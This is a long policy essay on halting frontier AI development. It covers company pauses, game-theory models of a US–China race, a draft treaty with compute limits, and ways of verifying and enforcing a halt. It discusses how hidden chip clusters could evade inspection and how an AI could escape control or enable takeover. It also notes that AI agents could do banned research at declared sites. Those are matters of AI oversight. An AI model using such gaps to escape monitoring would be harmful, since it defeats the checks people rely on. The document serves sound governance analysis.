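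Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for such research. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

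OpenAI's statement on the same day proposed limits instead of delays. Altman and Brockman want the industry to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with proof that people can monitor what the model is doing. They propose using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. UA.News reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate it differently, so comparisons would be difficult. The statement doesn't explain what should happen to a company that ignores the limits.

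These episodes show that a company can pause unilaterally despite competition. Two companies stopped valuable work while their rivals continued, and neither dropped out of the race. But the pauses with a stated length lasted only weeks, and most pauses came after something had gone wrong. They show that companies can give up a small part of a lead, but fall far short of showing that one would give up its position.

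Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The best evidence is a document Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October, in which it had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". The author accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the filing could bring legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could confirm whether a pause happened if they had full access and were free to publish.

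### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The listing raised about $81 billion, the most in history. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announcement was marketing. Anthropic had released new models ten days before the listing, so the delay affected only a training run the public couldn't see, not the products it sold that quarter. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

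An older form of the charge is regulatory capture, in which a market leader helps write rules that burden its competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Safety rules could plausibly favor market leaders, because testing and security requirements cost a rich company relatively less than a new one, and if every company slows down together, the leaders stay in front. Competition authorities normally suspect a cartel when competitors agree to hold back a product. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

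Albergotti, a technology journalist who covered the dispute, concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it" and that they really disagree with Sacks about the technology. UA.News reports a different reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that regulatory capture usually takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. But in October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, so at least some of the lobbying was not public.

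The losses Anthropic accepts for safety are better evidence of its commitment than anyone's sincerity. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company that wanted only to look careful could have given up less, though a reputation for safety may also win customers and staff, which is an assumption behind the Race to the Top.

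Whether the rules are good doesn't depend on the motives behind them. Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies, so they would do little to hold back small start-ups, but they could still hamper a challenger close to the frontier. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he would not exempt companies from liability just because they complied with the federal law. A market leader seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

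Amodei agrees with his critics that voluntary action is not enough, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. A federal law could remove that danger within the United States, but it would not bind a developer in China, so the American government would then face the choice its companies face now, whether to stop if others continue.

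## When rival states would choose to race or to stop

A government that could halt AI development at home would still not know what its rivals would do. Researchers usually study this problem with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most of the work on AI considers two states, generally the United States and China, each of which either stops or races. The table shows what each result is worth to one state. The values for the other state are the same with the roles reversed.

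| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We stop** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

If racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state is then better off racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

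If that cell is worth only 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each state prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only if it expects the other to race. Both stopping and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to stop.

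The dispute over AI is largely about whether a state would be better off racing ahead alone if the other side really stopped.

### The case for racing

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, quotes it at length and disagrees with it. Aschenbrenner argues that if both governments took AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also see that economic and military supremacy was at stake. A state that fell months behind might stay behind for good. Any treaty would be unstable, because a signatory could break it and reach superintelligence before the others reacted. He adds that countries have struggled to agree even on climate change, which he thinks is a much easier problem.

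Hunter Ash, another writer quoted in the post, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a model for stopping AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its rival holds back for fear of retaliation. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is the same as firing it. A state that kept its promise to stop would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built an aligned system. Ash concludes that stopping makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50%.

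Amodei took a similar view in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. He said that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep going, and that only truly convincing evidence of danger might change this.

The forum post tests the argument with a simple model. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and nothing changes if neither side builds. If a state loses control of its system, which happens with probability q, everyone gets −D. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then worth

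(1 − q) × 1 − q × D,

which is below zero if q is greater than 1/(1 + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Ash's 50% is right only if human extinction is no worse than victory is good.

Whether a state prefers to stop when its rival stops doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a state whose rival has stopped cannot lose. Fear of defeat still matters, since a state that fears it more must trust its rival more before it will stop. But that fear can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the post raised a better objection, that an ageing leader who expects superintelligence to keep him alive may value victory far more than any strategist would.

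### How racing adds to the danger

The risk is fixed in these simple games, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) lets the competitors choose it. Each of n teams has some ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

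Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

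The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 2. At this value, a difference in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
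| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' abilities usually adds to the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. But when ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone's ability to be public than for each team to know only its own. Having more teams can also be slightly safer when each knows only its own ability. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five is seldom weak.

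The model suits a world in which nobody considers stopping. It also leaves out the main reason for stopping, because in the model a disaster is never worse for a state than its worst enemy's success.

### Roussel's thresholds

Roussel and colleagues let states stop, and let a catastrophe be far worse than defeat. Their paper of May 2026 is a preprint that nobody has peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model has five quantities:

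- Δ (delta), the capability gap, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero for equal rivals.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win. Both states pay it.
- σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty. The larger it is, the more luck decides who wins.
- s is the safety level. It is 1 for a state that stops and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

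If the rival's safety level is s′, a state can expect

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant. Racing against a rival that has stopped raises the chance of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

Setting the value of stopping equal to the value of racing gives two thresholds for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Stopping is the best reply to a rival that stops if

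C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1,

and to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × Q − 1.

When two equal rivals both stop, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If only one stops, the state that races wins 81.8% of the time, and safely 69.5% of the time. Racing therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points but brings a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Dividing 19.5 by 12.3 gives the lower threshold, 1.59.

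If the rival is already racing, a state that stops has only an 18.2% chance of winning, and the world still faces a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Joining the race raises the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 points, to 15%. The upper threshold is therefore much higher in this case, at 8.86.

Here is what each result is worth to a state at three values of C:

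| C | Both stop | It races alone | It stops alone | Both race | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Depends on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both stop |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma and Trust is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a state should stop only if it is sure enough that its rival will stop too. The threshold is 79% at C = 2 and 20% at C = 5.

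The fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. If C is at least 1.35, the leader should stop regardless of what the other state does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state will not stop unless C is at least 3.56, since racing against a cautious leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Between those values, the leader stops and the weaker state races. Above 3.56 both stop, and the leader doesn't have to trust the weaker state to do so. If the United States is well ahead, this result is more encouraging for a halt than the one for equal rivals, provided China also thinks a catastrophe would be that bad.

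A smaller prize makes stopping easier. With equal rivals and W = 0.7, the two thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91, because losing safely is now worth 0.3 instead of nothing, which makes a catastrophe worse by comparison. With either prize, the lower threshold is the point at which the gap between a safe loss and a catastrophe is 1.59 times the gap between a safe win and a safe loss.

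According to the model, anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than defeat by ten times as much as defeat is worse than victory should stop even if the rival races. Many people would accept that comparison, but few of them would advise their own government to stop alone, which is a reason to examine how the model reaches this result.

### Caution is not prohibition

The model's results depend heavily on the 15% risk, a figure no survey reports. The same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If racing brought as much speed at a risk of only 5%, the thresholds for equal rivals would be about 6.8 and 32. A government that trusts its engineers would then race even though it thinks extinction would be terrible.

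Uncertainty, σ, has a smaller effect. It controls how much luck matters in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two chances of winning always add up to one, so somebody always builds it. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

A more serious problem is that the model's "moratorium" represents maximum caution, not a prohibition. When both states stop, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk, and each has a 50% chance of being the one that does. A state that stops alone also keeps an 18% chance of winning, which is hard to reconcile with having stopped.

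If stopping instead means building nothing, a state that broke a joint prohibition would be certain to win the race, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing alone would therefore be worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If life under the prohibition is worth 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, C must be at least 2.33 for both states to comply. If it is worth no more than defeat, perhaps because people go without the cures that AI would have brought, C must be at least 5.67. A joint halt can still be stable, but only if states fear catastrophe more than the original model suggests.

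A unilateral prohibition does much worse. If the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway, the risk is 15% whether or not a state joins the race, and joining at least gives it a chance of winning. Stopping alone is therefore never the best reply, however large C is, so Safe Harmony no longer occurs.

A state could again have reason to stop alone if doing so made its rival more careful. Armstrong's model suggests that a state takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. If the rival would accept a 10% risk when running alone but 15% with a competitor close behind, stopping alone would be the best reply once C reached 8.5. Much therefore depends on whether stopping would have this effect, and there is hardly any evidence on that.

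The model also makes the usual simplifications, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that two states choose only once and that the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence, although the loser might still build its own. It also treats each state as a single person, but a US president facing an election may value a quick success more than the country's long-term safety, and companies lobby for their own interests.

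### When the choice repeats

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), draws a similar distinction between two games, using fewer variables. In its model, two countries each develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x of getting there first, where x is less than one half.

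If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4, and the countries can both hold back only if they put the danger above that. Once one country accelerates, the other always does better by following, because it pays c either way. Abraham and colleagues admit that this would change if two racing countries created more danger than one.

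In their more interesting version, the countries choose repeatedly whether to race or stop until one of them builds artificial general intelligence. In ordinary repeated games, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating later. That threat is weaker here because building artificial general intelligence ends the game, and nobody can then punish the winner. The countries' earnings from AI in the meantime therefore become important.

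Suppose that each country commits to one pace until somebody succeeds, and that the expected gain from accelerating exceeds the danger by 2. If the chance of arrival in each round is 10%, a country will keep to the normal pace if that yields at least 0.22 more per round than racing. If the chance is 50%, the normal pace must yield at least 2 more. Restraint is easier when arrival seems far off, so waiting for clearer signs of danger could make an agreement harder. But those signs may be what convinces governments that the danger is large.

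A slower country probably would not earn more in the meantime, because better models normally bring in more money. It could earn more if rushed products caused accidents and a public backlash, or if both countries would otherwise spend heavily just to keep up with each other.

### How decisive a lead would be

All these models require an estimate of how much winning the race is worth. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes the winner would gain what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world completely. If the prize is smaller, a state has less reason to race and less reason to fear losing.

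Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence could give one state complete military dominance, and argue that this makes racing to build it irrational. To give a state such dominance, the system would have to defeat its enemies' nuclear deterrents. It would also have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack before it was complete. Sudden improvement would leave people the least time to work out how to control the system. A rival that expected total defeat would also have strong reasons to steal the system or bomb the data centres. Victory would give the few people in charge of the system the same dominance over their own country, so an American success could end American democracy.

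This is a strong reply to anyone who makes both assumptions. The power to overwhelm armies, which makes superintelligence seem worth racing for, would also make it the most dangerous kind of system to lose control of. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, stopping together is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and stopping alone 0. A state with those payoffs should stop if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of stopping.

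They concede that a rational state might still build. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, building is the smaller risk. This conclusion depends heavily on how bad domination is compared with extinction. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back brings a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of domination. The United States should then build only if it considers domination at least 44% as bad as everyone dying.

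In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning the race would let a state dominate its rivals. There may be no single step in capability that is decisive. A state whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead would be difficult to gain because copying advances is easier than making them first, and because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. Military strength also depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons.

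The best counter-argument is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one before anyone steals or copies the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a rapid process would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that doesn't control its AI has no advantage over anyone. That is true, but it only reduces the expected benefit of winning, because a government that was confident about alignment would still see a chance of permanent supremacy.

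They illustrate their argument with a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which stopping together is worth 3, racing alone 4, racing together 2 and stopping alone 0. The dangers of a race lower racing together to 1, and doubts about the prize lower racing alone to 3. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing is still as good as stopping against a rival that stops and better against one that races, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival should race. To get a stag hunt, racing alone must be worth less than 3. It could be, because extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, a possibility they mention in a footnote but leave out of their numbers.

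In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories that use AI. Bauschard points out that a better benchmark score does not produce drones. An advantage matters militarily if it works outside the laboratory, beats the other side's defences and lasts longer than the gap between two product releases. Amodei writes that a lead in AI could let China dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of Chinese domination more than he demonstrates it.

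A large lead would also frighten the other side. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. But Beijing might see such a lead as its last chance to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought US companies were close to success. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that whoever reached superintelligence first would still have to stop everyone else from getting it. Other governments would see this coming and have strong reasons to seize or destroy the winner's system first.

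The evidence is therefore mixed on how much a state would gain by winning, but the case for racing doesn't depend on that alone. It is weak if a lead would not be decisive, because losing would be tolerable. If a lead would be decisive, a race is much more likely to end in war or loss of control. Racing makes the most sense for a government that expects a decisive lead, trusts its ability to control the system and thinks its rival will be unable to interfere.

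### What each government believes

The stag hunt requires both governments to fear catastrophe enough. Suppose, in Roussel's case of equal rivals, that the United States puts C at 5 and China puts it at 1. China would race even if the United States stopped. The United States would stop if China did, but knowing that China would race, it would race too, because its own figure is below 8.86.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. They cite experts' warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. Their evidence is out of date for the United States, where President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and his administration published an AI plan that July with "Winning the Race" in its title. In China, Xi Jinping has mentioned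 loss of control in a speech, which is weak evidence of what his government would give up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes the speech but finds it hard to interpret.

Some researchers also doubt that China was racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in mid-2025 that no race to artificial general intelligence had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. They also cited a 2025 study that found no good evidence of such a race in Chinese rhetoric or spending. If that was right, American politicians who announced a race may have helped to cause one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they didn't think any rival was certain to do so.

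That leaves out the hardest case, a rival that probably will race. For a government that can't tell which game it is in, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI, rather than try to win or restrict the pace. These precautions are sensible for a state whose rival gets ahead, but they would do little against a system that nobody controls, and that danger is the reason for considering a halt.

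If both governments fear catastrophe enough that each would stop if it believed the other had, the remaining problem is trust, which inspectors could reduce by verifying that both have stopped. Inspectors can do much less about a government that would rather race even if its rival stopped, unless the rival can also punish it for cheating.

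## Whether a joint halt could be agreed, checked and enforced

A government that would rather race may still keep an agreement to stop if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating and other states to punish it. Take the joint prohibition from the last section, and a state that thinks a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (C = 1). Cheating is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 to this state, and complying is worth 0.5. Suppose that inspectors have a chance d of finding a secret project in time, and that other states then shut it down and impose a penalty P. The state will comply if

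(1 − d) × 0.70 + d × (0.5 − P) ≤ 0.5.

With a penalty of 0.3, the inspectors need at least a 40% chance of finding the project. With no penalty, they would have to be certain of finding it, because a state caught cheating would end up no worse off than one that complied.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty with detailed rules for inspection and punishment. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build such a system, so members would also give up work that "materially" advances towards it.

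The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. These are its main limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training run above 10^24 | Illegal, unless officials exempt it, for example for medical use |
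| Further training of a model made before the treaty | Illegal above 10^23 |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Legal only at a declared, monitored site |

The limit of 10^24 operations is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, and by mid-2025 companies had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have published many of them and no government could recall every copy.

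Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore exceed the lower limit but would struggle to exceed the upper one.

Governments would have 120 days to find and declare all larger clusters, and would update the list every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the council that runs the treaty could limit production to prevent any state from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

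Companies could still run existing AI at the declared sites. At least with the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between chips would allow people to use a chatbot but not train a new one. Inspectors would also use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to check it. If they could not be confident about what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Security devices built into the chips might replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take two to five years to develop.

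The draft bans research into better training methods, as well as work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. A centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs this way.

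States that stayed out of the treaty would receive no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Members that cheated, and non-members that tried to build superintelligence, would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their work. Scher and colleagues clearly contemplate force, since they compare the creation of one superintelligence outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

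They would phase in the treaty, starting with measures that build trust and openness. They admit that secret state projects could defeat it, that better algorithms could make small computing clusters dangerous, and that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

### What inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing such agreements. Two of them, the MIRI draft and the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* by Ben Harack and colleagues, recommend many of the same measures, such as inspectors, cameras, satellite images, electricity records and whistleblower protection. *How to Catch a GPU* adds an estimate of how small a site can be before these measures fail.

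A halt could probably be enforced at declared sites, because officials who remain unsure whether a site is complying can cut its power. New chips also seem easy to track, because few companies can make them or the equipment they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory could not currently produce frontier chips.

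Finding existing chips that a state has hidden is much harder. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the training times implied by Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What could reveal the site | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Its size and electricity use | 3 hours | 12 days |
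| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since its coolers resemble a supermarket's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

In one test, software analysing satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single public study. But the test included no deliberately hidden sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea as another possible hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone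 could train a frontier model there.

A secret training run slightly above 10^24 operations would probably do little harm, since companies have already trained larger models. But a hidden site of 10,000 chips could reach a hundred times the limit in four months, which would be more dangerous. A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Miotti and Aguirre have each proposed banning runs above 10^27, which the same site would take more than three years to reach. But that would let companies train models with a thousand times as much computing power as the MIRI draft allows. And unless the ban on research works, within about six years better methods could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^27 today.

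Satellites cannot detect a new training method on someone's laptop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban, aimed at secret projects, declared organisations and chips, and the spread of dangerous technology. Many checks of this kind depend on people talking to inspectors. These checks are more promising if a project needs several hundred rare specialists, because any of them might defect.

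AI that can do research makes the ban harder to check. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that just running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. Since then, Anthropic fellows have used AI agents to invent and test training methods. A declared data centre could now use an old model to do forbidden research without training anything. Besides checking for new training, inspectors would have to find out what the model was working on, which Scher and colleagues concede is much harder.

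Several weak checks are more likely to catch a violation together than any one of them is alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines over 20 methods into six layers, though many of the methods need further research. Five independent methods, each with a 10% chance of exposing a secret project, would together have about a 41% chance. That would be barely enough to deter the state described at the start of this section if the penalty were 0.3, and far too low to reassure a government that expected its rival to cheat anyway. The methods may also not fail independently, since a state can block several at once on its own territory.

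### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an alternative that needs no treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build it. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks, and that this situation could prevent escalation if states managed it carefully.

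This arrangement requires less agreement than a treaty, because even a government that fears only its rival's supremacy would have a reason to stop that rival's project. States can already carry out cyberattacks, whereas the inspectors and much of the equipment described in the MIRI draft do not exist yet.

It depends, however, on each side judging the other's progress correctly. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but the last step before superintelligence may look like any other training run. Suppose that a state gives a rival project a chance k of success, which would cost the state L, and thinks that bombing the project would stop it but carry a chance w of a war costing Z. Attacking is then worthwhile if

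k × L > w × Z.

If defeat and war are equally bad, the state should attack once k exceeds w. Its rival may think that k is small or w is large, conclude that the threat is a bluff, and carry on.

Better security could make the threat of attack more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Yet companies need good security to stop criminals and hostile governments from stealing their models. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, so it may start a war without ending the danger.

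Deterrence by sabotage is more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. The MIRI draft also relies on threats, but only after other measures have failed. Under its limits, every government would know in advance what counts as a violation, and inspectors could settle a false alarm before anyone attacked.

### The costs of enforcement

A halt strict enough to work would put many people under surveillance. Officials would track researchers, question them about their work, inspect private training data and decide which research could be published. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. AI research involves many more people than nuclear research does, and some of them would not know whether their next idea was legal. About 70,000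 people attend the main AI conferences, according to Scher and colleagues.

The draft would also give the American and Chinese governments great power over other countries. A hospital in Brazil that wanted to train a diagnostic model with 10^23 operations might need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, although officials could exempt medical projects. Either government could veto relaxing the limits, so one could prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to resume development. Other countries would be more likely to accept the agreement if they had a vote, but giving them one would make the rules slower to change.

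The most serious risk of enforcing a halt is war. Intelligence agencies would often be unsure whether a suspicious building was an illegal data centre, because aluminium smelters and paper mills also use a lot of electricity day and night. Suppose that one suspicious site in a hundred hides a secret project, and that analysts flag 90% of such projects but also 5% of innocent sites. Only about 15% of the flagged sites would hide a secret project. Inspectors could visit the flagged sites to find out which ones did, but a country outside the treaty would not have to let them in. If that country also had nuclear weapons, bombing a site there on such evidence would be reckless.

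Some risk of war might still be worth accepting. Suppose a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%, but enforcing it might start a nuclear war that killed a billion people, an eighth of humanity. If we count only people now alive, the halt would save more lives than it took, on average, as long as the chance of that war was below 40%. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction only to 9.5%, the chance of war would have to be below 4%. A country that cannot show how much safer a halt would make everyone therefore has a weak case for threatening war over it.

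### Why earlier restraint held or failed

States and scientists have tried before to hold back dangerous technologies. Their success depended heavily on whether others could detect violations, how much money was at stake and whether the technology could win a war.

| Case | Visible? | Profitable? | Militarily decisive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Large plants were, but secret work was possible | Civil nuclear power looked promising | Yes | Failed |
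| Nuclear test bans, from 1963 | Mostly; small underground tests were hard to detect | No | Tests improved a decisive weapon | Largely held |
| Non-proliferation, from 1970 | Declared plants were, hidden ones less so | Civil nuclear power was | Yes | Held with a few exceptions |
| Biological weapons ban, from 1975 | No | The weapons were not, but related medicine was | Doubtful | The Soviet Union cheated |
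| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Within a small field | Not yet | No | Held, then scientists resumed |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Within a small field | Not yet | No known use | Too early to say |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres are, hidden chips and ideas are not | Very | Possibly | Undecided |

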